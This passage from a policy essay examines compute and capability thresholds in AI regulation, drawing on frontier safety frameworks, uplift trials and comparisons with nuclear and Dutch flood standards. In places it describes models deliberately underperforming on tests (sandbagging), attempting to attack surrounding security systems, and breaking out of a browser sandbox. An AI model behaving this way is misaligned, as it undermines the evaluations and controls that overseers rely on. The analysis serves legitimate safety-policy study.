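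Even if some developers do hold back, the method that economists used in France would probably not detect it. Suppose that 30 models a year are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a tenfold range around 10^26. The number expected between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 is

30 × log₁₀(1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.4

If only a few developers deliberately stopped short of the threshold, a researcher couldn't distinguish that from chance. Most leading developers also don't publish their compute totals, so the researcher would often have to rely on estimates that are wrong by more than the width of this band.

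Developers may also change what they count instead of what they build, as some French firms did when they under-reported their headcount. The EU's treatment of distillation leaves room for this. Suppose a company trains a parent model of 400 billion parameters and uses it only to teach a smaller model, which it sells in Europe. The company can leave the parent's training out of the smaller model's total. It must count the operations used to generate private training data, but at two operations per parameter per token, generating a trillion tokens takes only 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model could be very capable and still be well below 10^25 FLOP, in which case the Commission would have to designate it individually.

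## Setting and applying a capability cut-off

Three American states require the largest AI developers to have safety frameworks, in which the developers state how capable a model has to be before it needs stronger safeguards. A capability cut-off should determine what the developer does once it has a model's test results, while training compute can only identify which models are worth testing.

### From a harm to a test result

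To set and apply a capability cut-off, the developer describes how a harm would happen, names the ability an AI model would contribute, chooses a test as a proxy for that ability, decides which test result marks the cut-off, and specifies the safeguards that result triggers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if it can measure the capability and describe a plausible route from it to such a harm. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Some capabilities get no threshold at this step. OpenAI dropped political persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria, and Anthropic's policy still has no threshold for hacking.

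One of OpenAI's scenarios for biological weapons is a terrorist attack with a known agent. The attackers in this scenario lack expertise, so OpenAI considers whether a model could give a "novice", someone with basic technical training, meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI calls this level High and requires safeguards before release. At the next level, Critical, a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development too.

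Nobody can test this ability directly, because that would mean asking novices to make a weapon. OpenAI instead tests related skills, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a given capability level. Passing a threshold is only one piece of evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

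There are therefore two cut-offs: a description of a dangerous ability and a test score that stands in for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also rely on descriptions. Google DeepMind calls its descriptions Critical Capability Levels. It runs early-warning tests and then makes what it calls a holistic assessment (Google DeepMind, 2025), which includes deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

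| Framework | What is in numbers | What is a judgement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Part of the threshold for automated AI research | Both weapons thresholds, and whether a model has reached any threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Indicative test scores, part of the Critical level for AI self-improvement | Whether a model has reached High or Critical | The leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
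| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Early-warning tests | Whether the risk is acceptable | The company |

A threshold with a number in it can still be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if, among other conditions, AI capabilities advance at double the normal rate, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 a year, the doubled rate multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9), not 18. No test measures this speed-up, so somebody has to estimate both the actual rate of progress and what it would have been without AI's help.

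### A trial of help with planning a biological weapon

Anthropic published an unusually complete example of a test in May 2025, in the system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It tested whether either model could significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background obtain and use weapons such as biological ones. If so, the model would need stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, including better protection against theft and filters that block dangerous content.

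Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic explains elsewhere that it compares AI with the internet because the internet is the easiest alternative to get. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a list of the key steps.

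The measure was uplift, the average score with the model divided by the average score without it:

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had set two cut-offs. Uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out the dangerous ability. It released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them.

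The numbers support that caution. Opus 4's uplift would have been exactly 2.8 if the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift is 1.8 to 3.6, and 2.8 is well inside it.

No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5, because when the control group scores 25%, even a perfect score with the model gives an uplift of only 4. Anthropic had an alternative criterion, "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also impossible to meet, because the assisted group would have needed 105%. If it means the assisted group's own score, 80% would have been enough.

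The 2.8 figure is derived, like the ones from climate scenarios. Anthropic attributes it to a threat analysis but doesn't show which assumptions lead to 2.8 rather than, say, 2 or 4. It also says that it is unsure how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. Trials that use written plans leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, so Anthropic called them substantially weaker proxies. It kept a similar cut-off for them to be conservative.

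The trial was one of several tests behind the decision. Their results conflicted, and no formula combined them. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 at which Anthropic would count the ability as present. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of Anthropic's cut-off of 27.

### When a score can't settle the question

Suppose the cut-off is 50% of some kind of task and a model passes 9 out of 20, or 45%. Another 20 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. A common formula for the range of plausible true pass rates is

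(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.45 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 26% to 66%, so we can't tell from the test whether the model is above or below the cut-off. A model that would pass 60% of all such tasks has about a one-in-eight chance of passing 9 or fewer out of 20.

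With 20 tasks, the model would have to pass no more than 5 to show that its true pass rate is below 50%, and at least 15 to show that it is above 50%. A score of 45% would show that the true rate is below 50% only if the test had about 380 tasks. Tests of dangerous abilities are usually much smaller, partly because experts have to write the tasks and often grade the answers.

The same formula gives intervals for two of Anthropic's programming tests. In one, the cut-off was success in 20% of attempts at a single task. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (an interval of about 21 to 47%) and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (about 15 to 46%). Only Opus 4's interval is entirely above the cut-off, but Anthropic took the cautious reading and counted both models as above it.

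In the other test, Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 problems, or 40%, against a cut-off of 50%. Anthropic averaged ten runs, which reduces the effect of chance in each attempt but not in which problems the test contains. If the 42 problems are a sample of all such problems, the confidence interval for the model's success rate could be as wide as 26 to 55%. Anthropic recorded the model as below the threshold, but the score alone doesn't establish this because that range includes 50%.

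One remedy is to set two cut-offs with a zone between them. In its virology tests, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the ability out and scores above 80% as ruling it in, and it investigated further when scores fell in between. This accounts for error in the scores better than a single cut-off does, but the developer still needs a rule for models that remain between the two. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 when it couldn't rule the danger out.

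### Prompts, tools and models that recognise a test

A score also depends on how hard the testers try to get the model to succeed. If a model passes a task with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 20% of the time with one attempt succeeds at least once 67% of the time with five. The same model would therefore be below a 50% cut-off if tested with one attempt and above it if tested with five.

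The right measure depends on whether an attacker could tell which attempts succeed. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on questions about creative biology, but its best answers out of 30 attempts averaged 0.81. Anthropic used the lower figure because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was correct. Someone trying to break into a computer can run each attempt and see whether it works, so the best of many attempts would be the better measure in that case.

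Test scores also depend on the model's tools, its refusals and how it is prompted. Anthropic ran one set of biology tests without search or specialised software, and a model would probably have done better with them. Developers often test a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, since a refusal can look like a lack of ability. That version can still understate a model's ability. On one virology task, the ordinary versions of the Claude 4 models scored higher than the versions without refusals. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some earlier tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely.

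OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better prompts and tools. A model that falls just short of a cut-off in March may therefore reach it in June. The developer can allow for this by setting the test cut-off below the capability level that worries it, but someone has to guess how far below.

Scores can also be too high. If the answers are in the training data or on the internet, the model may reproduce a solution it couldn't have worked out.

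A model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it can do 60% of the tasks but deliberately fails a quarter of those, it scores 45%. Adding more tasks would narrow the interval around 45%, but the score would still understate the model's ability by 15 percentage points. OpenAI's framework recommends finding a way to overcome sandbagging or assuming a conservative upper bound for the model's real ability.

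Recognition could distort tests of behaviour in the same way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and the newer Astra in none. This is good news if Astra behaves the same way outside tests, but a model that recognised the trap would also have scored zero.

### How developers decided in 2026

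Many of the easier biorisk tests no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests and clearly beat the experts. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

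Anthropic now uses two weapons thresholds. A model at CB-1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and released the general-access version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as before.

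*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that the September decision rested mostly on sessions in which people, some of them experts, tried to get dangerous help from the model. The model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Such sessions resemble the real threat more closely than a quiz does, but another panel might judge the same answers differently, and outsiders have no score to check.

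Some decisions rest partly on comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Anthropic also compares Sonnet 5.5 with Opus 5.5, which it had found to be below the higher thresholds. Such comparisons save work and are reasonable when the new model really is weaker. They are riskier when developers accept a model for being only slightly better than the last one, because five successive gains of 10% compound to 61%. Anthropic recognised this danger in 2025, when it declined to treat a score similar to an older model's as strong evidence of safety.

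OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched Astra break out of a well-protected browser and take control of an operating system.

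On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, which requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. No test score corresponds to "many", so this conclusion was also a judgement, though it was based on much stronger evidence than a quiz score just below the cut-off.

### From a voluntary cut-off to a legal duty

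California's SB 53 doesn't set a capability cut-off, but a large developer must comply with the thresholds it describes in its own framework. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A number that a company chose for itself can thus become legally binding on it, even though no legislator considered that number.

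*Trust but Verify (2026)*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. The outside auditors that Illinois will require can fairly easily check whether a developer ran the tests it promised. Checking whether a model "significantly" helps a novice is much harder, because two competent experts may disagree.

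These laws therefore give developers a reason to be vague. A company that publishes a cut-off of 50% and ignores a score of 55% has clearly broken its framework, but one that promises to consider all the evidence can decide either way on the same score.

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to define risk tiers for each systemic risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. Developers must also state in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The Code lets each developer choose its own tiers, so two companies can sign it and set different cut-offs.

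The best-known company policies may not be the ones the law enforces. Anthropic handles its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the California law and the EU Code, and describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. A company may be able to break a promise that appears only in its voluntary document without violating its legal framework, although a false public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could still be illegal.

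### Whether a developer may loosen its own cut-off

A developer may generally revise its capability cut-off. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, and all 12 policies allow for revision. SB 53 also allows changes, but a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

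Anthropic keeps the most detailed public record of its changes. Its 2023 policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 this became a "checkpoint" that led to more testing and faster work on stronger safeguards, but no longer required them automatically. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at that level, didn't require the stricter safeguards. It also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to rush.

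A developer can also keep the cut-off the same and weaken the safeguards required above it. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the threats behind the standard didn't depend much on the few employees who could steal a model.

The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some situations, such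 as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse. Both points seem right. The new policy also requires regular public risk reports, which give outsiders more to examine, though mostly in the company's own words.

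The wording of a threshold can matter as much as any number. In March 2025 Anthropic's higher weapons threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state program. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold to match the threat more closely, and it now covers only models that can replace scarce, world-leading specialists. A month later Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but was below the threshold. That conclusion would have been much harder to defend under the 2025 wording.

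OpenAI's framework allows looser safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, find that loosening them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Astra also tested the framework's rule for models at the Critical level, which was that OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, but continued smaller-scale training. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, so the threshold was not the only cause. OpenAI restarted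 a large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the company said it could not rule out the Critical level.

Whether this honoured the promise depends on when the safeguards counted as specified. The 2025 framework set no standard for the Critical level, so OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged its own compliance while the model was on hold. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August. The threshold slowed OpenAI down and led to stronger protection, but it was not the automatic stop that a reader of the framework might have expected.

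### Fixed cut-offs or overall judgement

People who favour fixed cut-offs want to set them before anyone knows which model they will delay. Once a model is ready, its developer has spent a lot of money and competitors are close behind, so a flexible standard is most likely to be relaxed just when it matters. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped to devise these policies in 2023, describes the original aim as forcing developers to work urgently on safeguards. This partly worked. Anthropic says its earlier policy pushed it to build better filters for dangerous biological content.

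A fixed cut-off also lets outsiders see when a developer has crossed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for hacking vague and says it is very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports some of Google DeepMind's latest changes but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

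Most arguments for overall judgement concern weaknesses in the tests. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance, and because a fixed list can miss new risks. A cut-off on an old quiz may now catch almost every model, including harmless ones. Judgement can also account for things a score leaves out, such as leaked answers or a model that failed only because it lacked a tool.

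Judgement becomes less reliable as models approach a threshold. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that Opus 4.6 had reached its threshold for automated research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that readers didn't have to rely on the threshold decision alone.

Fixed cut-offs are most useful where a test is new, hard to pass from memory and large enough to give a narrow margin of error. Few tests of dangerous abilities meet all three conditions for long. Where a test doesn't meet them, a cut-off can still determine who has to justify a decision. For example, a rule could require safeguards above a certain score unless an independent reviewer accepts the developer's reasons for leaving them off.

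Judgement can be stricter than a numerical threshold. Had Anthropic applied the threshold mechanically, it would have released Opus 4 without the extra safeguards. Caution was feasible because, by Anthropic's account, the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost. Anthropic expects that one company might be unable to carry out alone the measures it once planned for more capable models. A developer in that position has far more to gain from deciding that a close result is below the threshold.

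## Drafting and revising a threshold

Lawmakers have to write a threshold before anyone knows which cases will fall close to it, whereas a developer can use judgement when a test result is close. The threshold's wording largely determines how much harm a badly chosen number can do and who can correct it.

### The drafter's choices

A limit makes sense when the quantity itself does the harm and regulators can measure it well. Fine particles damage people's lungs, so limiting them directly reduces harm. Training compute is only a proxy for harm, and a limit on it would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones, so a trigger is usually better. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* also allows a middle course, in which a developer above the threshold takes precautions at once, such as tighter security, and may drop them if tests show that the model doesn't need them.

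A fixed rule is easy to apply. A speed limit would be nearly useless if every driver could argue in court that he had been driving safely. A rebuttable presumption lets a party correct a mistake, but it takes up the regulator's time and favours companies that can pay for lawyers and tests. It is worthwhile when the number often covers the wrong cases and the party can prove it.

If a rule uses several measures, joining them with "or" catches more dangerous models than joining them with "and". Suppose two measures each miss 20% of the dangerous models, independently of each other. A rule that applies when either measure passes its threshold misses 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2), while a rule that requires both misses 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). In practice the misses overlap, so "or" helps less than this. California uses "and" for its heaviest duties, which apply only when a developer passes both 10^26 operations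 and $500 million in revenue. The EU's AI Act is closer to "or", because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP based on other criteria. One is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users.

Any metric added to a threshold must also be measurable. "Effective compute" adjusts training compute for better training methods, so it could track capability more closely. But Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because researchers don't agree on which performance test to base it on.

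An absolute threshold lets a developer work out before training whether the rule covers its model. A relative one, such as a tenth of the largest training run so far, rises as training runs grow, but a developer would need to know its competitors' totals, which many keep secret. With either kind, the drafter has to decide whether to set the threshold above or below today's leading models. A threshold above them covers only future models, whose abilities are the hardest to predict, while one below them leaves a margin of safety but creates more paperwork. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a buffer of about a factor of ten, because developers keep finding ways to improve models after training. A regulator worried about what models trained with 10^26 FLOP can do now would then set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

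A threshold in a statute has the approval of an elected legislature, and nobody can change it quietly. An agency can react faster and usually knows more about the subject, but companies can lobby it with less publicity. The 2023 US executive order combined the two approaches by setting thresholds that applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, which the order required the Secretary to update regularly.

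Finally, the drafter can set a review date. Otherwise, an official can leave the threshold unchanged without ever having to explain why. However, a fixed date also lets opponents of the threshold know when to start lobbying.

### The American reactor safety goals

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, tried to define how safe they should be. It published proposed goals for comment in February 1982, started a two-year evaluation in March 1983 and issued the final policy statement in August 1986. The statement set two numerical aims for people living near a plant. Their risk of dying promptly from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

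Other accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the first aim works out at 5 in 10 million. Nobody can measure such a risk at a plant. Engineers can, however, estimate how often a chain of failures would damage the reactor's core, and the two are related by

R = F × q

Here R is a neighbour's yearly risk of a prompt death, F is the core damage frequency, and q is the chance that a core-damage accident kills that neighbour. If F is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the plant meets the health aim as long as q is no more than 1 in 200. The NRC used 1 in 10,000 as a subsidiary objective, but that figure can substitute for the health aim only under an assumption about q, which depends on the containment building and on evacuation. A hundred reactors with this core damage frequency would have one core-damage accident per century on average.

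Staff at the NRC (1997) wrote that the safety goals were no substitute for the agency's regulations and did not define adequate protection. But they were already using the 1 in 10,000 objective to decide which "backfits" (new requirements for existing plants) would reduce risk enough to be worth pursuing.

The figure entered licensing decisions through Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the agency issued in 1998 for owners who want to change the terms of a plant's licence. The guide looks at how much the change would add to the core damage frequency:

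| Increase per reactor-year | Will the NRC consider the change? |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Normally yes, even without a calculated total |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Normally no |

Suppose an owner wants to test a pump less often, which would add 5 in a million to the plant's risk. If the total after the change would be 0.85 in 10,000, the NRC will consider the request. If it would be 1.25 in 10,000, the owner will probably have to reduce the risk some other way first. A total above 1 in 10,000 does not break any rule, and the guide is not binding. The guide also requires the NRC to look at backup systems and safety margins, so a low total does not guarantee approval.

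According to the NRC (1998), its advisory committee on reactor safeguards recommended in a letter of August 1996 that core damage frequency become a fundamental safety goal. The committee also wanted the agency to derive guidelines for individual plants from the goals. The NRC (2000) acknowledged that a new goal might reinforce its aim of having no reactor accidents, but its mission was to protect the public and the environment, and it saw the safety of the reactor itself as the owner's responsibility. The commissioners rejected the change, a committee member recalled at a meeting that December (NRC transcript).

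The estimate was very uncertain, so it was sensible to use it, along with other evidence, as a trigger for closer examination. The policy statement was less clear about how officials would use the numbers, and by 1998 the staff were considering changes to make it consistent with practice at the time. A drafter who states an aim should therefore also state which decisions officials may base on it.

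### The Dutch flood standards

In February 1953 the sea flooded about 2,000 square kilometres of the south-western Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built each dike to withstand the highest flood observed at its location. The commission that the government appointed after the disaster asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be.

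Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, treated this as a question of cost. Raising a dike by X metres costs money now, but reduces the expected damage in every future year. In the simplest version, the total to minimise is

I₀ + kX + (100 p₀V / δ) × e^(−αX)

Here I₀ is the fixed cost of starting work, k is the cost per metre, p₀ is the yearly chance that the sea rises above the present dike, V is the value of what a flood would destroy, δ is the interest rate in per cent, and α describes how quickly the chance of a flood falls as the dike gets higher. The total is lowest when the last bit of height costs exactly as much as the damage it prevents:

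X = (1/α) × ln(100 p₀Vα / δk)

For the central part of Holland, van Dantzig's cautious estimates were a present dike height of 4.25 metres, p₀ = 0.0038, V = 10 billion guilders, α = 2.6 and k = 42 million guilders. He set δ, the interest rate minus the growth of wealth, at 2. The expression in brackets is then about 118 and its logarithm is 4.77, so X is 1.83 metres and the dike should be about 6.1 metres high. The yearly chance of a flood would then be about 1 in 31,000.

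Van Dantzig's full calculation also included the slow sinking of the dikes relative to the sea, and doubled V to allow for human lives and other things without a price. It gave 6.73 metres. He thought that combining all the extreme values was rather pessimistic and that roughly 6 metres would be safe enough.

The doubling adds 27 centimetres to the height. Based on the figures for the 1953 flood, it amounts to valuing each life lost at roughly a million guilders. Van Dantzig wrote that no science could determine this factor and that the responsible authorities should choose it. He added that part of their decision was already hidden in the values he chose for the poorly known constants.

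The threshold's meaning then changed when it became law. *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (Expertise Network for Flood Protection, 2017) reports that the commission calculated that the yearly chance of a flood in this area should be 1 in 125,000. This became a rule that dikes must safely withstand a water level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. The two are compatible because a dike that safely withstands one level will often survive a somewhat higher one. But reading the legal number as the accepted chance of a flood overstates that chance by a factor of more than ten.

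Another problem was that the threshold stayed the same while the country got richer. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, calls van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" for a growing economy. It specifies how much to raise the dikes but not when to raise them again, and it returns to the same flood probability each time. If the value of the property behind a dike grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, and the chance of a flood has to halve to keep the expected damage the same. Eijgenraam's recalculation suggests that the legal standard for central Holland was too low.

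The Netherlands recast the standards in 2017:

| | Before 2017 | Since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What the number describes | The chance of a water level that dikes must withstand | The chance of a flood that kills people or does substantial damage |
| Where it applies | A whole ring of dikes | One of 234 segments |
| What it is based on | Mainly the cost of dikes compared with the damage | Also each resident's risk of death and, in six segments, the chance of a very large death toll |
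| Values for each place | One | An alert value and a lower limit |

Everyone behind a dike now has the same basic protection, a yearly chance of dying in a flood of no more than 1 in 100,000. The Delta Programme gives 2050 as the deadline for achieving this. The permitted flood probability P follows from

P = 0.00001 / (m × (1 − v))

where m is the share of people present who would die in a flood and v is the share who get away beforehand. If 1% would die and 35% get away, P is about 1 in 650. In a small, deep polder (land below the water level, enclosed by dikes), 10% might die, and P is then about 1 in 6,500. If comparing costs and benefits gives a stricter value, the stricter one applies.

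The new thresholds for the segments around central Holland range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000, so some look looser than the old 1 in 10,000 and others stricter. The Expertise Network for Flood Protection concludes that the requirements are in practice stricter almost everywhere. One reason is that they account for length, since a longer dike has more places where it can fail. Comparing an old threshold with its replacement is therefore useful only if both measure the same thing.

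The revision also set two thresholds, an alert value and a lower limit. If a segment's flood probability rises above the alert value, its manager must inform the minister and may qualify for a subsidy. The lower limit is a higher probability, the maximum the law permits. The gap between the two gives the manager time to rebuild the dike before the flood probability reaches that maximum.

The standards don't change automatically when economists revise their estimates of the discount rate or the value of a life. They are evaluated every twelve years to see whether there is reason to adjust the numbers.

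### Who can change the AI thresholds

Article 51(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The Commission's power to amend the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 and is extended automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

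So far the Commission does not appear to have used it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities, based on an internal note. But the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The published Article 51 still gives 10^25.

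Lawmakers had another chance to revise the threshold when they amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left it and the duties attached to it unchanged. The regulation's amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56. It delayed many rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, but as Mondaq points out, it didn't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. This is weak evidence that lawmakers still thought 10^25 was right. A year earlier, the Commission had preferred to keep the threshold separate from the wider simplification of EU digital rules.

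It's also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler read the Act as covering the most advanced models at any given time, so the threshold should rise as those models get larger. Article 51(3) lists "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while better hardware affects how many companies the rule covers but not how dangerous their models are. Heim and Koessler think new evidence about which models are dangerous should also count, as should society's ability to defend itself, but the article mentions neither.

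California's SB 53 sets its numerical thresholds in the statute, so only the legislature can change them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer and recommend any changes to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. By contrast, the Commission can change its threshold itself, but has no deadline for doing so.

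### Stability and the cost of an old number

People who make long-term investments want a threshold to stay the same, and most respondents in the COP26 survey preferred stable climate goals. A steelworks or a dike lasts for decades, whereas training an AI model usually takes months, and crossing 10^25 FLOP brings duties to test and report. AI developers therefore need much less notice of a change, but they do need to know the threshold before they start training, because they can't undo a training run.

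How often a threshold should be reviewed depends on how fast the conditions behind it change. Van Dantzig assumed that the dikes sink relative to the sea by 0.7 metres a century, or about 8 centimetres in twelve years. With α = 2.6, this raises the yearly chance of a flood by about 24%. If wealth grows by 1.9% a year, the growth rate behind the 2017 standards, a flood would also destroy 25% more. The expected damage is then 56% higher after twelve years.

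Training compute for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year. A threshold meant to track those models therefore becomes as outdated in four months as a Dutch flood standard does in twelve years. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators check compute thresholds at least every couple of months. That is a reasonable schedule for checks, but developers would find it hard to plan if the threshold changed that often.

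An outdated threshold can overload a regulator even if nobody objects to the extra paperwork. As more models cross the threshold, a regulator with enough staff to examine 20 of them properly may have 100 to oversee. It then has to choose among them by a standard that isn't in the law and that nobody has debated. Raising the threshold makes the choice easier but also exempts models that may still be dangerous.

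It would probably be better to have two thresholds, as the Dutch do. The lower one would require only a short notice to the regulator and could stay fixed for years. The higher one would trigger the expensive duties and change once a year, with advance warning. The regulator could then keep track of older and smaller models without requiring a full risk assessment for each. Developers would have to check two numbers instead of one, which seems a small burden.

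Some drafters may prefer a sunset clause, under which the threshold lapses unless the legislature renews it. This guarantees a debate, but oversight would end by default if the legislature deadlocked. It seems safer to keep the old threshold in force and require the regulator to publish its reasons for not changing it.

### Redrafting a threshold

Some summaries of the AI Act contain a sentence like this:

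> A general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

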